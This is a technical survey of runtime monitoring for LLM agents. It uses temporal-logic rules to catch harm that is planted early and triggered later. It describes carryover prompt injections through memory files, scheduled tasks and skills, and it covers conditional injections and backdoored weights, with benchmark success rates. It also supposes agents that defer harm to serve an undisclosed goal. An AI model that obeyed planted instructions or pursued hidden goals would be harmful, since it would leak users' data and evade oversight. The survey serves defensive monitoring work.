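# Runtime verification with temporal logic for catching deferred harmful actions in agent traces

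## What does a runtime monitor check, and what is a deferred harmful action?

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A program called a monitor reads the record of what the system does and compares it with a rule written in a formal logic, often a temporal logic. The field got its name around 2001 and was first developed for conventional software. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict before they act. Temporal logic seems especially suited to catching deferred harmful actions, in which an agent takes a step that seems harmless, such as saving a note or scheduling a task, and that step causes harm many events or several days later.

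### Agents, traces and sessions

An agent is a language model that acts through tool calls. The software around the model offers it tools, such as one that sends an email and one that writes a file. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then picks its next step. Its reasoning between calls affects the outside world only through these calls, as Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026).

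The trace is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A call and its result are separate entries, so the trace can distinguish an attempt from an effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) draws this distinction: if a safeguard blocks a call, the attempt still belongs in the record, although nothing in the world has changed.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the software discards the conversation, and the model itself retains none of it. Anything that outlives the session is persistent state. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms. One is a memory file, which the software silently places before the model's instructions at the start of every new session. The other is a file of standing tasks, which a timer prompts the agent to open and carry out at fixed intervals, every 30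 minutes by default. The agent writes to both files with its ordinary file-writing tool, so a line it saves in one session becomes an instruction to it in later sessions.

Commercial and hobbyist agents work similarly. The manual page *Automation and tasks* for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, describes a scheduler that runs outside the model and keeps its jobs on disk so that they persist through a restart. OpenClaw can also run a scheduled job in its own session, separate from the user's main conversation.

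A deferred harmful action is harm done at a later step that depends on something set up at an earlier, harmless-looking step. Persistent state makes this possible. The earlier event is the planting step and the later one is the triggering step. An agent could plant something by mistake or as part of its own plan, so the definition doesn't require an attacker, but the best-studied cases involve one. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Xu and colleagues call an injection a "carryover attack" when it is stored in persistent state and takes effect in later sessions. Such attacks worked at least some of the time against all five models they tested.

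### What a monitor does, and what other methods do

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. In the version of the logic they recommend, the verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from making a payment until it has checked the user's identity. If the agent pays first, the verdict is "violated", and if it checks first, the verdict is "satisfied", whatever it does next. Until it does either, the verdict is "undecided". A monitor can work offline, on a recorded trace, or online, reading events as they occur, but only an online monitor can help prevent a violation.

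Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which takes a model of the system and establishes whether every possible execution of that model obeys the rule. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two by computational complexity. For nondeterministic finite automata, a simple kind of abstract machine, deciding whether one given trace is acceptable is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it can be done efficiently. Deciding whether all traces of one automaton are acceptable to another is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods can take exponential time. Model checking is also hard to apply to agents because it needs a model, and nobody has a tractable description of everything a large language model might do with a mailbox. Runtime verification needs no such model, and Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, recommends it particularly for black-box systems, which an observer knows only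 through their executions. However, a clean verdict applies only to the run that was checked and doesn't show that other runs would obey the rule.

Testing also covers a limited number of executions, but the tester chooses the inputs and tries to vary them enough to expose faults. A monitor works with whatever inputs arise in use. Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing, and note that leaving a monitor in the finished product amounts to "testing forever". Continued monitoring has some appeal for deferred harm, since the damaging event may come weeks after testing ends.

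A developer might instead ask a second language model to judge whether anything in the trace looks wrong. Xu and colleagues decided against such a judge when they built the scoring program for their benchmark. An attacker who can write text into the trace can write text aimed at the judge, and the judge's answer also varies with the wording of its prompt and with random sampling. Fixed rules return the same answer on every run, and a third party can audit them. Xiao and colleagues also reported that their rule checker took orders of magnitude less time per call than the alternatives they compared it with. But a judge has the large advantage that it can interpret free text. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, say their monitors cannot handle policies about the meaning of free text. A temporal rule can refer to a threatening email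 only if another component has already labelled the email as threatening.

Temporal monitors of this kind also do not check the model's reasoning. Those of Kekatos and colleagues read messages, tool calls and tool results, and neither observe nor constrain what happens inside the model. Ferrando therefore argues that a model's claim to have approval for an action is not evidence of approval, which has to come from an event that the model cannot simply assert. Two agents that make the same calls for opposite reasons get the same verdict, unless something else in their traces differs.

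### The operators of temporal logic

Most rules use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. LTL adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not", and most rules need only five of these operators. Pnueli's operators describe what happens from an event onward, and later versions add operators for what happened before it. Havelund and Rosu built early monitors for these later operators at NASA's Ames Research Center and described them in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*.

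| Operator | It holds at an event when | Example about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| always | the condition holds at this event and at every later one | The agent always stays within its spending limit. |
| eventually | the condition holds at this event or at some later one | The agent eventually reports back to the user. |
| until | the second condition holds now or later, and the first holds at every event before that | The agent sends no email until the user approves the draft, and the user does approve it. |
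| once | the condition holds at this event or held at some earlier one | The user has at some point approved this refund. |
| since | the second condition held at some point, and the first has held ever since | Nobody has edited the task file since the user last reviewed it. |

Authors define temporal operators in slightly different ways, which can change a verdict. In *Reelay* (2026), a software framework for monitoring temporal rules, "once" counts the current event as part of the past. Bollig takes stricter versions of "until" and "since" as basic, which require the second condition to hold at an event other than the current one.

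Kekatos and colleagues combine the operators "always" and "once" in a simple rule for agents: always, if the agent takes a destructive action, then someone has once approved it. They replayed recorded attacks through a monitor that checks such rules. In one recording, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the record. The monitor reduces these four calls to an approval followed by a destructive action and raises no alarm, even though every recording in the collection is an attack. The verdict is logically correct, but the problem is that the translation from tool calls to logical events counted the call to "confirm_for_deletion" as an approval.

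### Safety and liveness

Rules about time come in two basic kinds. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that are now standard, building on earlier work by Leslie Lamport. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, if an execution violates the property, then some finite opening stretch of it already guarantees the violation, however the execution continues. "The agent never deletes a file without the user's prior approval" is a safety property. An unapproved deletion breaks the rule immediately, and restoring the file from a backup doesn't undo the violation.

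A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. For example, a rule might say that whenever the user schedules a task, the agent eventually carries it out. A monitor can never report a violation of this rule while the agent might still act, because the task could always run later. Xiao and colleagues leave such rules pending and count a missing response as a failure when the session ends. This works for a refund request that the agent should settle within one conversation, but it works poorly for standing tasks, which are meant to run after the session ends.

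Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the "until" row of the table, the safety property is "no email before approval" and the liveness property is "approval eventually comes".

The distinction affects how to phrase a rule against deferred harm. A forward-looking rule would forbid saving tasks that will eventually cause a leak, but at the planting step the leak has not happened yet. A backward-looking rule can address the same concern by requiring that, whenever the agent sends out a confidential file, the user has at some point named the recipient. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) shows that the safety properties are exactly the rules of the form "always, some condition on the past". The backward-looking rule has this form, so any breach shows up in a finite trace, at the latest when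 the agent makes the call that sends the file.

### The running example and its harmless twin

The table shows two short traces, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful trace closely follows the opening case in Xu and colleagues' paper. An outsider's email leads the agent to save a standing task, and two sessions later the agent sends a payroll file to an address supplied in the email. In the harmless trace, the user asks for a weekly payroll report to go to the company's accountant. Xu and colleagues give a weekly status report as a typical reason for having a scheduler. In both traces, *r* stands for the address named in the saved task. The table omits routine tool results.

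| Event | Harmful trace | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Session 1** | | |
| 1. User message | The user asks for a summary of the inbox. | The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and for the payroll file to go to the accountant at *r* every Monday. |
| 2. Tool call | The agent opens the inbox. | The same |
| 3. Tool result | The inbox includes an outsider's email, which asks for a weekly task that sends the payroll file to *r*. | The inbox includes no mention of *r*. |
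| 4. Tool call | The agent saves a task: every Monday, send the payroll file to *r*. | The same |
| 5. Agent message | The agent summarises the inbox. | The agent summarises the inbox and confirms the weekly task. |
| **Session 2** | | |
| 6. User message | The user asks to move a meeting. | The same |
| 7. Tool call | The agent updates the calendar. | The same |
| **Session 3** | | |
| 8. Scheduler message | The scheduler wakes the agent to carry out its saved tasks. | The same |
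| 9. Tool call | The agent opens the task file. | The same |
| 10. Tool result | The file lists the payroll task with address *r*. | The same |
| 11. Tool call | The agent opens the payroll file. | The same |
| 12. Tool call | The agent emails the payroll file to *r*. | The same |

In the harmful trace, event 4 is the planting step and event 12 the triggering step.

Many current safeguards for agents inspect one call at a time. Kekatos and colleagues list typical rules of this type, such as refusing a payment above some amount, restricting the agent to the tools its task needs, and asking the user before any deletion. Every event in the harmful trace passes such a check. The user asked the agent to open the inbox, saving a task is an ordinary use of the task file, and an agent that handles payroll has to be able to open the payroll file and send email. A stricter check could refuse every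 recipient outside the company. That would stop event 12, but it would also stop the twin if the accountant works for an outside firm. Xu and colleagues saw a version of this trade-off in GLM-5, one of the models they tested, which tended to ask for confirmation before sending anything to an address that looked external. This blocked some attacks but also made the model worse at its legitimate tasks.

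No per-call check can solve this, because the tool calls in the two traces match one for one and all of session 3 is the same. Ferrando proves that if two traces are indistinguishable to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor with only that view can be right about both. The same argument rules out a temporal monitor that starts each session with an empty record. The two traces differ in session 1, where *r* arrived in an outsider's email in one and in the user's own message in the other. A monitor therefore needs a trace that runs across sessions and records where *r* came from.

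Such a trace records the difference from event 3 onwards, nine events before the leak. A monitor could in principle flag the task at event 4, when the agent saves it and no harm has occurred, or wait until event 12 and block the email. Flagging it early leaves more room to prevent the harm but relies on weaker evidence. Suppose the accountant had emailed to ask for the weekly file, and the user had told the agent to set up whatever the accountant wanted. Then *r* would have come from an email in the harmless case too, and a rule against saving addresses from emails would flag a legitimate task. The question is whether a rule over the history of events can separate the harmful trace from the harmless one, and how early.

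## How do harmful actions get planted early and carried out later?

In the payroll example, a task file holds the harmful instruction between the planting step and the triggering step. An instruction can also be stored in the conversation, a memory file, a reusable skill (a saved procedure the agent follows for similar jobs) or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Where the instruction is stored determines whether the planting step leaves an event that a monitor can read.

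### Classes by time gap

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how much time passes between the harmful content arriving and the harm occurring.

| Class | Time gap | Example | Planting event in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, instantaneous | None | The agent obeys an email as soon as it reads it. | Yes, but nothing is deferred |
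| T2, session-persistent | Ends within the session | An instruction waits in the conversation for a later message. | Yes, in the same session |
| T3, cross-session | Crosses at least one session boundary | The agent saves a line to memory and acts on it next week. | Yes, in an earlier session |
| T4a, drift | Open-ended | Long exposure to biased material slowly changes what the agent does. | No single event |
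| T4b, dormant | Lasts until some trigger occurs, possibly never | Training has taught the model a harmful response to a particular trigger. | None, because training came before the trace |

Chu defines T3 by writes to memory, but scheduled tasks and skills fit it too, since the agent stores them in one session and uses them in another. A T3 attack is hard to notice because the write and the later read both look ordinary and happen in different sessions. Chu therefore recommends auditing memory across sessions. Such an audit finds nothing in the T4b case, where the harmful behaviour is in the weights. Drift shows up only in statistics over hundreds of sessions.

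Chu, whose search ended in April 2026, found no benchmark that tested T3 or T4 attacks. Several groups have since published measurements, mostly for T3.

### Instructions that wait in the conversation

The shortest deferrals, from one turn to the next, need no persistent state. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injected instructions that take effect only once a stated condition holds. They paired each instruction with an immediate version that had the same goal and appeared in the same document, and tested both versions over two turns. In the first turn, the agent read the document while doing a harmless task for the user. In the second, the user sent a routine message that satisfied the condition.

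On nine production agents, including OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, the conditional version succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials and the immediate version in at most 3%. These figures are rough because each agent had only 30 trials per version, so the 95% interval around the 43% runs from 27% to 61%. Many of the agents also ran small, fast models. On seven models tested without a commercial product around them, over 896 matched pairs, the conditional version averaged 16.5% success and the immediate version 2.4%. Grok-4.20 carried out 34.2% of the conditional versions and none of the immediate ones. Neither set of figures describes the strongest models of late 2026.

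The delay seems to help the attacker by changing how the model treats the text. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, followed none of the immediate instructions but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always in the second turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues point out that by then the instruction is part of the conversation history, which the model trusts more than a newly opened document. Trial runs can also miss these instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes defences that first try the agent on a substitute task, and notes that a conditional instruction stays inactive unless that task happens to meet its condition.

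In these attacks the agent saves nothing, so a rule about file writes would never apply. The planting step is the tool result that brings the document into the conversation. The trace records this event, but another component has to label the document as containing a conditional instruction. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained a small text classifier that could do this. With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless documents, it cut the attacks' success rate in live tasks from 34.3% to 3.0%, though they did not harden it against attackers who adapt to it.

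### Scheduled tasks and memory files

CarryoverBench, Xu and colleagues' benchmark for carryover attacks, provides the most detailed measurements for persistent state. It has 101 attack tasks set in 12 kinds of personal-assistant work, such as banking, travel booking and code review. In 35 of the tasks, which serve as a baseline, the attacker aims to cause immediate harm. In another 30 the attacker tries to plant a scheduled task, and in the remaining 36 a line in the memory file. The attacker acts only once, by placing text where the agent will read it.

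The scoring program scores planting and triggering separately. Five more rounds follow the planting session, each with a fresh agent that inherits the files but not the conversation. For scheduled tasks, each round contains only the scheduler's standard prompt. For memory, the user makes a follow-up request for the same kind of work without mentioning the memory file. The table gives the results for five models as percentages of all attempts.

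| Model | Scheduled task: planted | Triggered in round 1 | Triggered in round 5 | Memory: planted | Triggered in round 1 | Triggered in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
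| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The models differ far more in how often the instruction gets planted than in what they do afterward. Of the planted scheduled tasks, 89% triggered at least once for Qwen3 and 100% did for GLM-5, Claude and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 had only one planted case. Planted memory entries were somewhat less reliable for the attacker, with the share that triggered at least once ranging from 44% for GLM-5 to 100% for Claude and GPT-5.4. The attacker's phrasing also mattered less than the model. In a side experiment on travel booking, planting rates ranged from about 13% to 94% across models, but only from 55% to 70% across eight styles of phrasing.

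Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay over the five rounds, though three models declined by one or two cases out of 30 on scheduled tasks. The stability is unsurprising, since the file doesn't change and every round gives a fresh agent almost the same input. The result shows that the agents didn't remove what had been planted, but it is weaker evidence about months of real use. When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks in Hermes, another agent runtime, Qwen3's triggering rate fell from 67% of planted cases in the first round to 33% in the fifth, and GLM-5's fell from 22% to zero. The planted note was still in memory, but the agents had found their own earlier output and concluded that the job was done.

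Whether a planted memory entry is triggered also depends on what the user asks next. In a further test on GLM-5 and Qwen3, repeating or paraphrasing the original request triggered between 54% and 83% of planted entries. Neither a different request in the same line of work nor an unrelated request triggered any of the 34. A planted entry may therefore go unused for a long time, whereas a scheduled task runs without a user request.

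Xu and colleagues also tried three defences given to the model as text: general principles of caution, explicit permission to review and edit the stored files, and a label marking those files as untrusted. These mostly affected planting rather than triggering. The general principles cut planting of scheduled tasks from 40.0% to 3.3% for GLM-5 and from 10.0% to zero for Claude, though Qwen3's rate rose slightly. Models with permission to edit the files did not remove or correct an entry in any of the five rounds. The untrusted label cut Claude's overall attack success from 16.7% to 3.0%, but both attacks that were still planted triggered. The one large drop in triggering, for GLM-5's scheduled tasks, was within the variation between repeated runs.

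This is probably because the warning and the planted instruction are both just text in the model's input at the triggering step, and reading a harmful task looks exactly like reading a legitimate one. Xu and colleagues suggest controls outside that text, such as gates on writes that persist after the session ends. A monitor that can hold a tool call would be one such control.

### From stored text to harmful action

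When an assistant has many memories and loads only the relevant ones, it must retrieve a planted memory before it can act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack sleeper memory poisoning and measures three stages: whether the assistant stores a false memory about the user, whether a later conversation retrieves it, and whether the assistant then acts on it. The planted text can be a plain statement of what the user supposedly prefers, so it needn't look like a command.

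When the six models managed their own memory, they stored false memories meant to influence an agent's actions in 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of attempts. Later requests on a related subject retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time, and the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of those cases. Unrelated requests retrieved it 13% to 18% of the time, and the models acted on it in 6% to 17% of those cases. When a separate program managed the memory, the complete attack succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases with a related request and in at most 5.0% with an unrelated one. This fits the CarryoverBench finding that planted memories mainly affect requests resembling the original.

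*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) followed 310 cases through 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, 59.6% of those led to the intended harm, and the whole chain succeeded in 50.3% of all cases. The paper's opening example shows that storage itself can create the danger. A document describes a payment procedure valid until 30 June, but the agent saves the payment details without the date, so the temporary arrangement becomes a permanent rule.

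These percentages aren't a ranking of the attacks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that unsafe writes, poisoned retrievals and delayed triggers each need their own denominator. For instance, the 60% to 89% that Pulipaka and colleagues report covers only cases in which the assistant both stored and retrieved the memory.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) shows that a leak rate of zero can be misleading. The experiment ran over four sessions. In the first, the agent read a planted document and could save its instruction. In the second and third, it did unrelated work. In the fourth, it received a request to review its stored policies and draft a status email. A run counted as a leak if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. Of 29 hosted models, 7 leaked in at least 90% of runs and another 11 leaked in some runs.

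Three models never leaked in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in their memory in most of those runs. They also sent almost no email, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied nothing to put in it. When Leong supplied the content and asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. The correct monitor verdict on each model's first 40 runs was therefore "undecided" rather than "satisfied".

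Leong's results also show why a monitor cannot treat every save as a planting step. Three other models called the save tool in most runs but never stored the attacker's address. Several Claude models stored it in a few runs, but as part of a security warning. A rule that flags any saved record containing an outsider's address would flag those warnings too.

A planted instruction can also persist outside memory. Removing the tool that recalls stored facts stopped the leaks in eight of nine models that Leong ran locally. In a separate test on Amazon's hosting service, three models without the tool found the original document again and rebuilt the instruction from it. They leaked in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. A monitor that connects harm only to earlier memory writes would miss this route.

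### Reusable skills

A skill applies to every job of its type, so one altered skill can affect many later requests. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks planted in the conversation, memory and skills under the same conditions, using 1,896 test cases and seven models. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. Corrupting stored information was more dangerous overall than storing an instruction to be carried out later. A monitor that relies on a classifier to spot commands can miss corrupted information, such as a wrong account number, because it contains no command. A language model simulated most of the tools in these tests, but Li and colleagues also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a working agent framework.

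*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of OpenClaw, also scores planting and later execution separately and includes skill files among the targets. It determines whether planting succeeded by comparing the agent's files before and after the session. A monitor could use the same comparison to detect file changes that never appeared as a tool call.

### Weights and evolving memory

When the harmful behaviour is in the weights, it was planted during training, before the trace begins. Chu cites work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained triggers into models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. The trace of such a model would contain the trigger and the harmful action, but nothing in it would mark the trigger as important.

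*Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses both a model's weights and an agent's memory. A malicious provider releases a model that passes safety tests but places hidden markers in its otherwise normal answers. An agent that builds its memory from past work stores these markers, and when it later retrieves them, they switch the model to harmful behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% to around 90%, with no contact from the attacker after release.

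This may be the hardest case for a monitor that looks for planting steps. The trace contains the planting events, but they are a normal answer and a routine memory update. An observer who doesn't know the markers has no reason to pick out those answers from thousands of others. The model would also pass a safety test that starts with an empty memory.

Memory can change an agent for the worse even when nobody hides anything in it. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) reports that agents which adapt to experience become less resistant to injections. During adaptation, users ask the agent to complete tasks described in files or messages and thank it when it does. The paper then tests whether the agent carries out such a task when asked only to read the file. No single "thank you" plants the harmful action, so this is close to what Chu calls drift. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security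 Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in a defence that learns from attacks. After observing a real attack, the defence writes itself an overly broad policy, which later blocks legitimate work. The attacker causes this without ever writing to the defence's memory.

### Harm from outsiders and harm from the model

There is now substantial evidence for harmful actions that other people plant, covering dozens of models, several agent runtimes and thousands of runs. Independent groups agree that many models act on what they have stored. Most tests used simulated tools and invented users, so they show that the attacks work, but not how often they happen in practice.

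None of these experiments measures harm that a model defers on its own initiative, for example by saving a task that serves an undisclosed goal. In the attacks by outsiders, the scoring checked for the attacker's address or objective, so it would have missed the model's own plans. The study by Wan and colleagues comes closer because the model plants the markers itself, but its provider trained it to do so. Hubinger and colleagues also deliberately planted the triggers they studied. Such work shows that a delayed behaviour can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces one. There is therefore no measured rate of self-deferred harm, and the lack of a measurement is not evidence that the rate is low.

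The distinction affects which rule would work. Suppose the agent in the payroll example had chosen the recipient *r* itself, with no outsider's email involved. A rule against saving addresses from emails would miss the leak, but a rule requiring the user to have named the recipient would still catch it at event 12, because that rule doesn't depend on who planted the task.

### What the monitor needs to see

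To catch an instruction that enters the conversation and is carried out later, the monitor needs the tool result that introduced the instruction, a label from a component that can read the text, and the later tool call. All three fall within one session.

The monitor needs a record of each save to a memory file, including the stored text, and of what each new session loads. If the software loads the file automatically, no tool call shows that the agent has read it. Some assistants also use a separate program to write the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested systems in which a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep, so the agent's own tool calls don't show the planting step.

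Scheduled tasks are easier to follow because creating the task, waking the agent and opening the task file can all appear as events. The monitor still has to connect the session that created the task with the one that runs it. Hermes starts a new sub-agent for each scheduled job, so a monitor that follows only the original agent would miss the triggering step. For skills, the monitor needs a record of every change to a skill file, including changes that come from outside the agent, and a record of which skill the agent was following when it acted.

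When the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights, the trace contains only the triggering step and whatever came shortly before it, so the monitor has to use rules about the harmful action itself, such as who may receive a payroll file. Drift has no specific early event to link to a later one, so detecting it requires comparing the agent's behaviour across many sessions.

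## How is a rule linking an early act to a later one written?

The payroll leak starts with an identifiable event, the agent saving the task, so a rule can refer to both that event and the later email. The simplest temporal logic cannot express the connection because it cannot distinguish between recipients. The full rule needs variables for data, and each simpler version fails on some variant of the example.

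### An approval before every send

Propositional past-time LTL works with a fixed list of statements, each true or false at every event. Suppose the list contains `send`, for an email that carries a confidential file, and `approved`, for an approval by the user. A first rule is:

```
always (send implies once approved)
```

The rule requires the user to have approved something by the time the agent sends a confidential file. The harmful trace contains no approval, so the agent breaks the rule at event 12. In the harmless twin, the user's request at event 1 can count as an approval, so the email complies.

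Suppose that at event 6 of the harmful trace the user also approves an email telling a colleague about the moved meeting. "Once approved" is true from then on, so the leak also satisfies the rule. A developer could add statements for each known recipient, such as `send_anna` and `approved_anna`, but nobody can list an attacker's address in advance.

Rules that cover only the order of calls, without connecting a value in one call to the same value in another, can still be useful. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes handwritten rules for a demonstration system of three agents. One rule requires that a transfer to the greeting agent be followed immediately by a greeting and then by a transfer back. The agents followed every rule in ten runs with a strong model, but they sometimes called tools in the wrong order when two of the three used a smaller model.

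### Approval of a particular recipient

First-order temporal logic lets statements take variables:

```
always, for every r: (send(r) implies once approved(r))
```

The approval must now name the same *r* as the email, so approval of the colleague's address no longer covers the attacker's.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar link in a rule for a shop's customer-service agent. Before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. The monitor checks ownership in the shop's database because the trace might not record who owns the order.

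Monitors often take a rule in reverse, as a description of a violation. Kekatos and colleagues use this form with MonPoly, a monitoring program for MFOTL. For the recipient rule it would be:

```
send(r) and not once approved(r)
```

MonPoly then looks for any *r* that makes the condition true. The remaining rules for the payroll example use this form.

### Time limits and counts

LTL has an operator for the next event but none for hours or days. MFOTL adds time intervals to the operators, alongside the variables. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, gives the example of a process that reads a credential file and makes a network connection within ten minutes. For the payroll file, a rule could require an approval under 24 hours old:

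```
send(r) and not once[0h, 24h) approved(r)
```

Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a log they wrote for the test. The user consented at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exported data at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48, although all three calls were identical.

A 24-hour limit suits a one-off action better than a standing task. In the harmless version, the user asks once for an email every Monday. If the user asks on a Friday, the first email goes out more than 24 hours later, so the rule flags it and every later one.

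MonPoly can also count events within a time window. Another rule from Kekatos and colleagues flags the third time an agent operates the same device within six hours. A similar limit on emails to one recipient would miss the payroll leak, which takes only one email, but it could stop a task that sent out a file every hour. Plain LTL can express a small fixed limit with nested operators. Xiao and colleagues instead use a separate counter, so their formula only has to compare the count with the limit.

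### Linking the saved task to the email

All the rules so far concern the email and its approval. A rule that also covers the planting step needs four statements about an address *r*:

- `untrusted(r)`: *r* appears in text from someone other than the user.
- `saved_task(r)`: the agent saves a standing task that names *r*.
- `confirmed(r)`: the user confirms *r* as a recipient.
- `send(r)`: the agent sends a confidential file to *r*.

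The linked violation is:

```
send(r) and
  ((not confirmed(r)) since (saved_task(r) and once untrusted(r)))
```

The formula means that the agent is sending a confidential file to *r*, that it earlier saved a standing task naming *r* after *r* had appeared in untrusted text, and that the user has not confirmed *r* since that save.

In the harmful trace, *r* appears in the outsider's email at event 3 and the agent saves the task at event 4. The "since" part becomes true at event 4 and stays true through sessions 2 and 3, because the user never confirms *r*. When the agent sends the file at event 12, the whole condition holds.

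In the twin, *r* comes from the user, so the condition inside the "since" is false when the agent saves the task. At event 10 the agent reads *r* back from the task file, and a crude labelling program might mark that text as untrusted. The rule still doesn't fire, because the agent saved the task before the text was labelled. But if the agent later rewrote the task to move the report to Tuesdays, the label would come before that save, and the monitor would flag the next report.

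Kekatos and colleagues use "since" similarly in a rule for a building. The rule forbids a setpoint above 28 unless maintenance has started and has not ended since. Here too, an earlier event changes the requirements for a later action until another event cancels the effect.

### Rules for the planting step, the triggering step or both

A rule could also forbid the planting step directly, or apply to the triggering step regardless of what led the agent to take it. The table's last column shows the harder harmless case from earlier, in which the accountant emails to request the weekly file and the user tells the agent to set up whatever the accountant wants.

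| Rule | Violation | Harmful trace | Harmless twin | Accountant's emailed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting rule | `saved_task(r) and once untrusted(r)` | Fires at event 4 | Silent | Fires when the agent saves the task |
| Triggering rule | `send(r) and not once approved(r)` | Fires at event 12 | Silent if event 1 counts as approval | Fires at the email, unless the user's general instruction counts as approval of *r* |
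| Linked rule | The "since" formula | Fires at event 12 | Silent | Fires at the email, unless the user confirms *r* after the save |

The planting rule catches every trace that breaks the linked rule, and catches it sooner, because each of those traces includes an earlier save of an untrusted address. But it also fires on every legitimate task that came from an email, even if the user confirms the address a minute later. Under the linked rule, one confirmation after the save covers all the weekly emails that follow.

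The triggering rule and the linked rule each catch cases the other misses. Suppose the user approved *r* last year as the recipient of a different confidential file. The triggering rule would accept the payroll email, but the linked rule would require a new confirmation because the agent saved the task after that approval. If the agent chose *r* itself, without any text from an outsider, only the triggering rule would fire. The linked rule also misses instructions the agent never saves, such as one it finds again in the original document.

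The triggering rule thus depends least on knowing how the harm was planned, but it requires approval for every recipient of a confidential file. The linked rule requires confirmation only in a suspicious situation, but it needs a more complete trace. A developer could use the planting rule to have the user questioned early, and one or both of the other rules to hold the email.

### Rules for finite traces

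The original LTL describes traces that go on forever. De Giacomo and Vardi defined LTLf in 2013 for traces that end, and Xiao and colleagues use it for agents. Its usual operators look forward, so the link runs from the planting step to the email. For one fixed address, the rule is:

```
always (untrusted implies
  always (saved_task implies
    ((not send until confirmed) or always not send)))
```

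Once the address appears in untrusted text and the agent then saves a task naming it, the agent must not send a confidential file there until the user confirms the address. The final "or" covers traces in which the user never confirms. Without it, an agent would break the rule in those traces even if it never sent anything, because "until" requires its second condition to hold eventually.

This formula and the "since" formula agree on the example if the trace covers all three sessions. Xiao and colleagues define a session as starting with an empty event history, so the software would have to pass on the relevant facts from session 1 as starting context.

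*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) combines finite-trace operators with variables. A variable ranges over a list that a program extracts from the trace, such as the files an agent has read, and the monitor checks the rule for each item. One of the paper's rules requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in some tool result. An answer with none of these, such as a bare refusal, passes automatically, and refusals produced most of the improvement the paper reports for larger models under a stricter prompt. The attacker's address would also pass, because it appeared in a tool result. To catch deferred harm, a rule has to depend on who wrote the text in that result.

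The appendix of the AgentLTL paper defines built-in statements such as "the agent called this tool" over the whole trace, not the current event. Developers therefore express order with special statements such as "Before", which compares the first call to one tool with the first call to another. A rule that the first approval must come before the first email would miss a second email that nobody approved. Developers can also add their own statements, which can access the current position in the trace.

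AgentLTL scores a set of rules from 0 to 1 by dividing the weight of the satisfied rules by the total weight. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of arithmetic workflow. Rules about the full sequence of calls failed most often, with pass rates from 11% to 69%. Blocking a violating call and warning the model raised the average score for five of the seven models.

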